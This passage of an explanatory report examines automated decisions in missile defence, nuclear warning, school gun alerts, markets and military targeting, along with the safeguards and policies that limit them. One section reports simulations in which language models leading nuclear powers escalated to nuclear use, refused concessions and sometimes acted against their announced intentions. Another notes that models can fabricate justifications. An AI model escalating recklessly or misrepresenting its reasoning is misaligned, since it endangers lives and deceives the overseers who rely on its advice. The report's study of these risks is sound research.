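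The police came because the cancellation did not reach everyone who had seen the alert. Fifteen people received the notification. The state inspector general found, according to the Baltimore Banner, that the principal opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image, which could have hidden the cancellation text. She noticed it only after speaking to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds. People also reported the alert with more certainty as they passed it on. An image that three reviewers had rejected reached the officers as a report of an armed person, much as one transponder reply came to be reported as an "F-14" on the Vincennes.

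The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. Fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects therefore needed police. Matthews cautions that the rest were not all mistakes, since some were replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

The system can also miss real guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. A lower threshold might catch more guns but would send schools more images like Allen's.

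### Time, reversibility and the cost of a false alarm

| | Time to decide | Can people undo a mistake? | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to about a minute | Rarely, once the interceptor launches | The deaths of an aircraft's crew or passengers |
| Cyber defence | Seconds to days, depending on the attack | Usually, unless the computer no longer starts | Interrupted work, or a worldwide outage |
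| School gun alerts | Possibly seconds, but 19 minutes passed at Kenwood | Yes, until armed officers confront someone | Fear and distress, and possibly a shooting |

The case for acting without human approval is strongest in missile defence, but only when a missile is really coming. A machine's mistake can leave people too little time to check it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide because the system had classified the aircraft as a missile. If the system had classified it correctly, the crew would have had no reason to hurry.

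In cyber defence, seconds matter when malicious software is spreading, but much of the work is slower. *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Over that period, leaving an alert unopened does more harm than having an analyst spend an extra ten minutes on it.

At Kenwood, a real gunman could have started shooting long before the police arrived, so the fast alert had already lost most of its value. The principal called eleven minutes after the cancellation. Checking the alert's status would have added perhaps a minute.

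## Could decisions at machine speed start or widen a war?

Decisions at machine speed could start or widen a war, mainly by leaving people too little time to discover that an alarm is false. No war is known to have begun this way, so the evidence comes from nuclear false alarms, a stock market crash and simulated crises.

### The pressure to act first

A country whose missiles and aircraft could be destroyed in a surprise attack has a reason to decide quickly, because it may have nothing left to fire if it waits. It can save time by letting junior officers or software order a launch. Its rival then faces an enemy that can strike with less warning and is more likely to strike by mistake, so the rival shortens its decision time too.

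An example with invented numbers shows how this can make both countries less safe. Suppose countries A and B can each allow either 10 minutes or 2 minutes to check a warning. A country that allows 10 minutes has a 1% chance a year of losing its forces in a surprise attack. Allowing only 2 minutes cuts this to 0.3%, because an attacker is less likely to succeed. But the chance that the country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and starts a war rises from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, and that war would destroy both countries. Each country's total risk is therefore its own risk of a surprise attack plus the false-alarm risks of both:

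| | B allows 10 minutes | B allows 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A allows 10 minutes | A 1.2%, B 1.2% | A 1.7%, B 1.0% |
| A allows 2 minutes | A 1.0%, B 1.7% | A 1.5%, B 1.5% |

Switching to 2 minutes lowers A's own risk by 0.2 percentage points whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both switch, each faces a risk of 1.5% instead of 1.2%, because each side's extra speed protects only that side, while its false alarms endanger both equally.

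The result depends on how likely a surprise attack really is. If the true risk were 0.3% with 10 minutes to decide and 0.1% with 2 minutes, switching to 2 minutes would make A less safe even if B changed nothing. A government that exaggerates the threat can therefore harm itself by speeding up its decisions. A country can also protect its forces without deciding faster, for example by putting missiles on submarines that are hard to find.

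AI could increase the fear of a surprise attack. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by the research organisation RAND worried that faster analysis of data from more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. This fear could arise even if the software couldn't find a country's missiles, as long as the country believed it could.

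Boyd's theory of the decision loop is a poor guide to a nuclear crisis. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, points out that Boyd wanted to disrupt the enemy's understanding of events enough to cause "fear, panic, and chaos". That may help a fighter pilot win, but a government in a nuclear crisis has good reason to want the other side's leaders calm and well informed.

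### The US false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. It also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Officials noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing, and satellites had detected no launches. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

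By then, ten fighters had taken off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, though he also had access to the military's records.

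After months of tests, NORAD's commander told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). Engineers would find it hard to test an automatic system against a fault that nobody knows how to cause.

The following June, a worn-out 46-cent chip at NORAD started putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. On 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. It took this precaution even when data were ambiguous, to help the bombers survive, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

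The rest of the response was much slower, and the extra time did not improve it. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website run by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the incident from declassified documents. About three minutes after the first warning, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack. Yet 24 minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would bring in the president, and this led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The alarm lasted more than half an hour. A Senate report suggested that the duty officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds this explanation too generous. He thinks the officers followed their checklists even though their own sensor data contradicted the display.

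Engineers then installed a program to catch the error, but it failed on 6 June, when false missiles appeared again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

A computer authorized to launch US missiles whenever a display showed a large attack for two minutes could have started a war on any of the three dates. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data in 1979 lasted three minutes. The false missiles stayed on the screen for at least two minutes on 3 June, and the false indications lasted 14 minutes on 6 June. But a computer that also required confirmation from a satellite or radar would have rejected all three alarms within seconds, sooner than the officers did. The danger in this example comes from acting quickly on a single input, so quickly checking that input against a second source would have been safer than working through a slow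 checklist.

Even a very accurate automatic launch system would have been dangerous because alarms were so common. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* counts 148 conferences about possible attacks between January 1979 and June 1980, or about 99 a year, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. At that rate, a machine that mistook 1 in 1,000 of these possible attacks for a real one would start a nuclear war about once every ten years. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

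The bomber crews could shut their engines down again, but starting them could have changed what Soviet officers saw. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked whether a US alert might trigger a Soviet one and start a "chain reaction", and a US defence official would not rule it out. A false alarm in one country can give the other accurate but misleading evidence. Soviet officers could have correctly detected American bombers starting their engines without knowing that a false alarm was the cause.

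### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite centre, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest that high clouds above a US missile base had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

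In Petrov's case, a computer with authority to respond to the satellites alone would have launched Soviet missiles because of a false alarm caused by sunlight. A cross-check would have taken longer than in the American cases, because Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. The satellites were meant to extend the warning from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, so the Soviets could have used the extra time to wait for the radars.

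Petrov's reasoning was good but would not work as a general rule. The American displays in 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, so an officer who judged only by the size of the attack would have believed them. The best evidence of a false alarm in both years was that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the computer automatically passed alarms like Petrov's up the chain of command, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. The Soviet Union also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. On a warning alone, its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. If this account is right, the policy of waiting was a stronger safeguard than Petrov's judgement, though people often credit him with saving the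 world. However, Podvig says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

### The flash crash

In each of these incidents, one side's machines made the error. Errors can also arise when several machines react to one another, as in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour.

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on an index of US shares. According to the official report's summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. This increased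 the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new long-term buyers had appeared.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that the high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. At the worst point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The futures price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. According to FIA, a futures industry association, such a pause lets new orders arrive while orders triggered by the falling price are waiting. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and they rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

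Rival forces' automated systems could start a fight even if no program malfunctions. Suppose a patrol drone flies close to an enemy ship, and the ship's software automatically jams its radio. The drone's owner has programmed other drones nearby to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so they fly towards the ship, and the ship's missile defence shoots at them. If each reaction takes two seconds, the shooting starts six seconds after the first drone came too close, and officers on both sides may not learn why until afterwards. Testing each program separately would probably not reveal the problem, and rival armed forces can't test their secret systems together.

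A pause does not always help, because some parties may stop while others continue. The exchange's pause stopped everyone trading the futures at the same moment, but many trading firms also had their own automatic safeguards, which stopped their systems separately when prices fell too fast. Some firms then withdrew from the market, leaving so few buyers for certain shares that some sold for a penny. A commander who switches off automatic defences during an attack has a similar problem if the enemy keeps firing.

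The analogy with war fails in several ways. The exchange could make everyone stop trading, but no authority can make two armies stop fighting unless their governments have agreed on a procedure beforehand. Falling prices eventually attract buyers who hope to profit, whereas an attack on a ship gives nobody a similar reason to restore calm. A missile strike also can't be undone, while the exchanges agreed after the market closed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

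Ships, bombers and troops need minutes or days to move, which often gives people more time to intervene in a war than in a stock market. The stock market is therefore a much better comparison for cyberattacks, electronic jamming and missiles already within range than for a ground invasion.

### War games with human players

War games let researchers study such interactions without waiting for a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, used one to examine AI and deterrence. It recommended evaluating whether new weapons and new ways of using them could escalate a conflict, and called for games with more scenarios. That seems the right use of a single game, because it can reveal a danger planners had overlooked but can't establish how often that danger would occur.

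Randomised games provide firmer evidence about causes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. Because this information can change while the crisis stays the same, the design directly tests the effect of fearing a faster enemy.

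### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play through many more simulated crises than busy officials can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London summarises two early studies of such simulations, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and poor at allowing for differences between opponents. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

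Payne then ran 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which each model also played itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored each action on a scale where 125 is a nuclear signal, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 full nuclear war.

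Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had an explicit deadline.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median of its highest action in each game | About 850 | About 850 |
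| Gemini 3 Flash: wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its open-ended games but in all of those with deadlines. Its opponents had sometimes learned to expect restraint and did not foresee the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

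At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear actions.

The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model chose, and only the model that made the move was told it was an accident. According to Payne's main account, GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice through accidents, after choosing actions rated 725 and 950, though some of his footnotes describe these as deliberate choices. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. An accident is more dangerous after rapid escalation because fewer steps remain below full nuclear war.

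### What can these simulations show about a real command?

A deadline in Payne's game was a final turn, after which a side that was behind had lost. The models could still write out their reasoning at length, so the result is evidence about the pressure of a last chance, which resembles the fear of losing one's forces. The game did not test decisions made with little time to think, such as having 30 seconds to read a radar screen. Payne also acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

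The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A cautious model was bound to struggle, so GPT-5.2's losses don't mean that restraint fails in real crises. Some escalation may reflect models playing to win. But the rules don't fully explain it, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4.

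Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Human leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne points out that we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use. People in a war game also know that nobody will die, so comparing models with human players leaves out the fear that real leaders would feel, which might make them hesitate or strike first.

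The simulations are even weaker evidence of how a whole command would behave. A real command has sensors, lawyers, allies and several people who can object, and Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But a tired staff could ask a model for options and describe the situation as a last chance, and Payne's results suggest that this wording could change the advice. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and models can answer the same question inconsistently, so an armed force would need to repeat such tests on the system it uses.

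### Can faster analysis give leaders more time?

One argument for AI is that people also escalate by mistake. The Soviet leadership feared that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in autumn 1983, was a cover for a real attack. Chatham House treats this as a case of misperception by top decision-makers, and it happened without a computer fault. Software that compared the exercise with previous ones and looked for other preparations for war might have reassured Soviet leaders, if they had trusted it.

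Better technology has also lengthened warning times. In the early 1960s, US radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later raised this to 25–30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive, though an attack from submarines near the coast could still come with much less warning.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a country has 15 minutes before missiles arrive, its staff need 6 minutes to assess the warning, and contacting the president takes another 3. The president has 6 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 1 minute, the president has 11. This gain comes from the same kind of technology that critics fear, but it lasts only if the government gives the president the saved minutes instead of setting an earlier launch deadline.

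AI decision support raises more concern when it recommends an attack or carries one out than when it helps people check a warning. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that AI decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. His claim is too broad, because a program that compares a warning display with the raw sensor data would have helped the officers in June 1980 and need not replace any of those abilities.

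The effect also depends on what the software analyses. Faster analysis of a country's own warning sensors gives its leaders more time without threatening anyone. But if the software speeds up the search for an enemy's hidden missile launchers, the enemy becomes more afraid of losing them and so more likely to fire early. The same company may build both tools on the same platform, and the enemy can't easily tell how a country is using them.

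Automation can reduce the pressure to act first. During the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if a nuclear attack had killed or cut off the country's leaders. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that transmitted orders to the remaining missiles. Leaders who trusted such a system could wait out a doubtful warning, because their deaths would not prevent retaliation. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people with so much automation. If the system wrongly indicated that an attack had taken place, those officers would have to recognise the mistake without being able to reach anyone above them.

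## Which safeguards reduce errors, and how much speed do they cost?

Many safeguards add no delay to an urgent decision, because staff can apply them before an operation, during strike planning, or afterwards. Fresh evidence from an independent source probably prevents the worst mistakes, but obtaining it is one of the checks most likely to cause delay. Researchers have tested few of these measures on military targeting, although some have a track record in other fields.

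| Safeguard | Tested or only proposed? | Delay before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Training and exams | Partly tested, but no experiment isolates the effect of training | None |
| Showing the evidence | Tested in simulators and experiments, with mixed results | Seconds to minutes |
| Expiry dates and automatic cross-checks | Only proposed | Seconds, or days if an entry needs a new image |
| A second, independent source | Worked in nuclear false alarms, no published trial in targeting | Seconds to days |
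| Review time set by stakes | Only proposed | None for missiles, up to days for buildings |
| Hourly limits on strikes | Only proposed | Hours |
| Automatic pauses | Used on stock exchanges, only proposed for targeting | Seconds to hours |
| Audits of random samples | Only proposed | None |
| Incident reports | Routine for other military accidents, proposed for AI | None |

### Training and visible evidence

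Training can teach operators where a system tends to fail, so they know when to check its output more carefully. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends exams for people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations, and regular certification of their units. Repeating the certification makes sense because staff leave and software updates can change which mistakes a system makes.

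The evidence that training works is only suggestive. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians did, but they may have been better at the task. Training can also do harm, as it probably did when it taught Patriot crews to trust their system and fire early. Kahn (2025) is more hopeful in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. She thinks putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security", but that armed forces can manage the risk better than companies because they control how their users train and work.

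If exercise organisers planted known errors among the detections in the XVIII Airborne Corps's "1,000 Decisions an hour", they could measure directly how many the analysts caught. Expecting planted errors would also give analysts a reason to keep checking when the machine is nearly always right. Training won't help analysts catch a mistake, though, if nothing they can see reveals it.

A display can show the image behind each recommendation, along with the image's date and source, instead of only a score. The Navy's TADMUS display presented evidence for and against an assessment, and crews performed better with it. But when Israeli personnel received more detail about a target, they were no longer more wary of software than of human officers. That is an improvement only if the recommendation is right. If staff spend 30 seconds looking at the evidence for each recommendation, 1,000 recommendations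 take just over eight hours of staff time.

Original evidence is more useful here than the software's explanation of it. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require models to produce readable reasoning that faithfully reflects how they reached an answer. Such records would help investigators after a mistake. But during an operation, an officer can see that a photograph is nine years old more easily than she can judge a page of fluent reasoning, whose faithfulness she can't check in a minute.

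### Old entries and second sources

A target database could record when someone last checked each entry and block a strike on any target whose last check is too old. A five-year limit would have required a new check of any entry for the Minab school that predated the wall between it and the naval compound.

A shorter limit requires more analyst time. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites and each recheck takes 20 minutes. With a 90-day limit, analysts would recheck about 111 sites a day, which would take 37 hours, or roughly a full working day for five people. With a one-year limit, rechecks would take about nine hours a day. A strike would be delayed only if its target's entry had lapsed. The main weakness is that a busy analyst may renew the date without looking at anything new, so the software should also require analysts to enter the date of the image they used.

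Software can also compare each proposed target with no-strike lists, public maps and earlier images within seconds. If it finds a new wall or a playground, it can block the strike until an analyst has reviewed the target. It will miss changes in a building's use that don't alter its appearance, such as when families take shelter in a warehouse.

A second source can catch some of these cases, but only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are wrong and a second source exposes 80% of the errors. Then 0.4% of proposed targets are wrong and go undetected. If a quarter of the errors affect both sources, that share rises to 0.8%.

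The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for checking a warning against other sensors. Staff could see within minutes that the alarms were false because satellites and radars already monitoring for launches had detected nothing. Checking a building can take longer, since staff may have to wait a day for a satellite or send a drone that another unit needs.

### A strike list with fixed reviewer hours

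Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, but this could leave very little time for each review. A 20-person cell that has 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000 targets a day would have only about 35 seconds for each of five reviews. The rule could work if staff considered far fewer targets or discarded most of them at the first stage.

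An alternative is to base the review time on how long a decision about a target can wait and how much harm a mistake would do. CSET similarly proposes that commanders decide in advance when and where staff may use the software, and adjust its settings as conditions change.

Consider an invented staff of ten reviewers who each work ten hours, or 6,000 minutes a day in total. They have 100 fixed sites to check for strikes two days away, 100 mobile launchers that usually leave after 15 minutes, and 50 incoming missiles. An equal split would give each item 24 minutes, by which time the missiles would have landed and most of the launchers would have gone. The commander divides the time differently:

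| | Minutes per item | Total minutes | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed sites | 50 | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 incoming missiles | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven errors remain. If the staff instead spent ten minutes on each site as well as each launcher, they would use only 2,000 minutes. Ten minutes is enough to reread a file but not to obtain and study a new image, so suppose they catch only one of the five wrong sites. Ten errors would then remain. The cell would also seem to need only a third of its reviewers, and a commander looking for savings might cut the rest.

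The long checks don't delay strikes if reviewers finish them before the planned strike times. If the list grows to 300 sites a day, the checks take 15,000 minutes, and the reviewers can finish only a third of them. The commander must then find more reviewers, postpone strikes or cut each check to less than 17 minutes. Postponing strikes does reduce speed, but the delay occurs because the number of targets grew faster than the number of reviewers.

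Reviewers can't check every launcher in time when many appear at once. They can pause work on the fixed sites, so ten launchers can each have a reviewer immediately. If 20 appear together, the second ten have to wait, and most of those will move away before anyone finishes checking them.

For incoming missiles, a last-second check could make things worse. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Missile defence needs earlier safeguards, such as the narrower criteria for what counts as a missile that the British inquiry thought Patriot should have had.

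### Hourly limits and automatic pauses

A limit on strikes per hour reduces the number of strikes a correlated error can affect before someone discovers it. Suppose 1,000 planned strikes all depend on one faulty database, and pictures of the damage reveal the fault after three hours. By then, the force will have made 600 wrong strikes at a rate of 200 an hour, or 120 at a rate of 40. The slower rate would lengthen the whole attack from 5 hours to 25.

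A small first batch seems a better tradeoff. The force could strike 20 targets, wait three hours for the pictures and then attack the rest at full speed. It would discover the same fault after 20 wrong strikes, with a delay of about three hours. A staged release would have contained CrowdStrike's faulty update in the same way. But in war an enemy would use the three hours to move whatever it could, so this method suits buildings much better than launchers. Neither a first batch nor an hourly limit reduces independent errors, and commanders may start to treat an hourly limit as a quota.

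An automatic pause stops new approvals when something unusual happens, much as an exchange briefly stopped futures trading in 2010. Reviewers' rejections could trigger the pause. Suppose reviewers normally reject 5% of proposals, and the software pauses whenever they reject at least four in a batch of 20. Chance alone would trigger a pause in about 1.6% of batches, or roughly once every four days if the staff review 300 proposals a day. If the system deteriorated and the rejection rate rose to 25%, each batch would have a 77% chance of triggering a pause.

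The trigger depends on reviewers noticing errors, so it wouldn't be set off by errors that come from an outdated database if reviewers check against the same database. The rule for ending a pause also needs care, because a single ambiguous order ended the Patriot launchers' standby in 2003. Missile defence should be exempt from these pauses, since an enemy could try to trigger one just before an attack.

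### Audits and incident reports

Investigations usually begin after a strike has visibly gone wrong. Auditing a random sample of cases can also find mistakes that nobody has complained about, including real threats that the software or a reviewer rejected. If 2% of 5,000 rejected candidates were real threats, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. At 15 minutes per case, checking the sample would take 25 hours, without delaying any strikes.

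Audits would also give reviewers the feedback that Holbrook's participants lacked. To provide that feedback, auditors need evidence that was not used in the original decision, such as later drone video or information from people on the ground. Conklin and colleagues apply the same principle in proposing to sample hidden security alerts.

CSET proposes a "responsible AI officer" in each unit who would report known mistakes to a higher authority, much as the services already report other mishaps. One unit's report could warn every other unit that uses the same model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want one named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting. This might make people more careful, but someone who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake. An armed force that wants both accountability and honest reports would probably have to be lenient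 with people who promptly report their mistakes.

### Why the US weapons directive leaves out decision support

The Pentagon's main policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities.

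These categories depend on what a weapon does once someone activates it. The directive applies to a drone that finds and attacks a tank unaided. But if Maven puts a building at the top of a list, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates, a person has formally selected the target. The directive therefore does not cover the software that proposed it, even if the officer approved it in five seconds.

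Rosen and Anderson-Samways say such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers presume it preserves human judgement, since it shapes the use of force but does not carry it out. They consider this presumption flawed. It was easier to defend in 2012, five years before Project Maven began.

Extending the directive would help, but it has gaps. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of its senior review of new weapons "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, the police or border forces.

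On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS favours treating the whole chain of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system, which would presumably cover decision support. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

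The 90 days ended on 3 September. In August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the 2023 version, and it is unclear whether a new one has replaced it. An update might not add restrictions. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that President Trump also wants the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

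Congress has so far concentrated on testing. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing until the framework is ready. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The five-second minimum that ARI wants Congress to adopt covers only autonomous systems, so it would not apply to a tool like Maven.

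### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It recommends that governments train personnel in a system's limits, test systems throughout their life, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Kahn notes that it also refers to automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, sets no minimum review time, and does not require a second source.

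At the United Nations, governments have concentrated on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

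The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts can build on their group's previous report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations meeting. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft of that report for reflecting areas where governments' views had converged. An earlier draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave out decision-support systems, as the US directive does.

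The United States and China have made broader, less detailed statements. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions.

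Even if Bessent's version is accurate, a president could satisfy it by ordering a war, however little time officers then spent on each target. The United States and China had been more specific about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the White House announced that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use them, and China's official summary echoed this, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

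### Do safeguards cost too much speed?

The best military argument against slow checks is that a slower force would fail to protect some people. Suppose an enemy launcher fires on a city once an hour, killing ten people each time, and moves 20 minutes after every launch. A staff that needs 10 minutes to confirm and strike it can destroy it after its first shot, but a staff that needs 30 minutes will keep striking too late, and ten more people will die every hour. These deaths would not appear in an audit of wrongful strikes. If the enemy skips such checks and wins the war as a result, many more people may die than the checks saved.

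Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, address a related problem, that assessments can lose their relevance before people can act on them. They would let software observe, analyse and carry out orders at machine speed, within limits that people set. But they would keep a person at the point of decision, because handing the decision to software would sacrifice accountability, which they call "an unacceptable exchange". In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, likewise said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Neither position settles how long that person should have to decide.

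The argument is convincing for launchers and incoming missiles, but most targets are not that urgent. A 50-minute check of a building fits easily into the 36 hours between when the US locks an air target list and when the first flights begin. If software shortens planning by 15 hours or more, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's estimates suggest, planners could spend a few of those hours on new images and still finish sooner than they do now.

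The present schedule is imperfect evidence, because slow planning limits how many moving targets a force can attack. In a war at sea, where ships and launchers keep moving, the share of urgent targets would presumably be much larger. For fixed sites, though, the side that starts a war chooses the day. The missile hit the school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran, so enemy action had not forced US planners to check that site in a hurry.

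Haste can also increase the harm from a correct decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical target that is about to move, so the software can offer only the aircraft already overhead, whose munition has a larger blast radius. A commander may reasonably accept the larger blast if the target is a launcher, but a building will not move, so the staff could wait for a smaller bomb.

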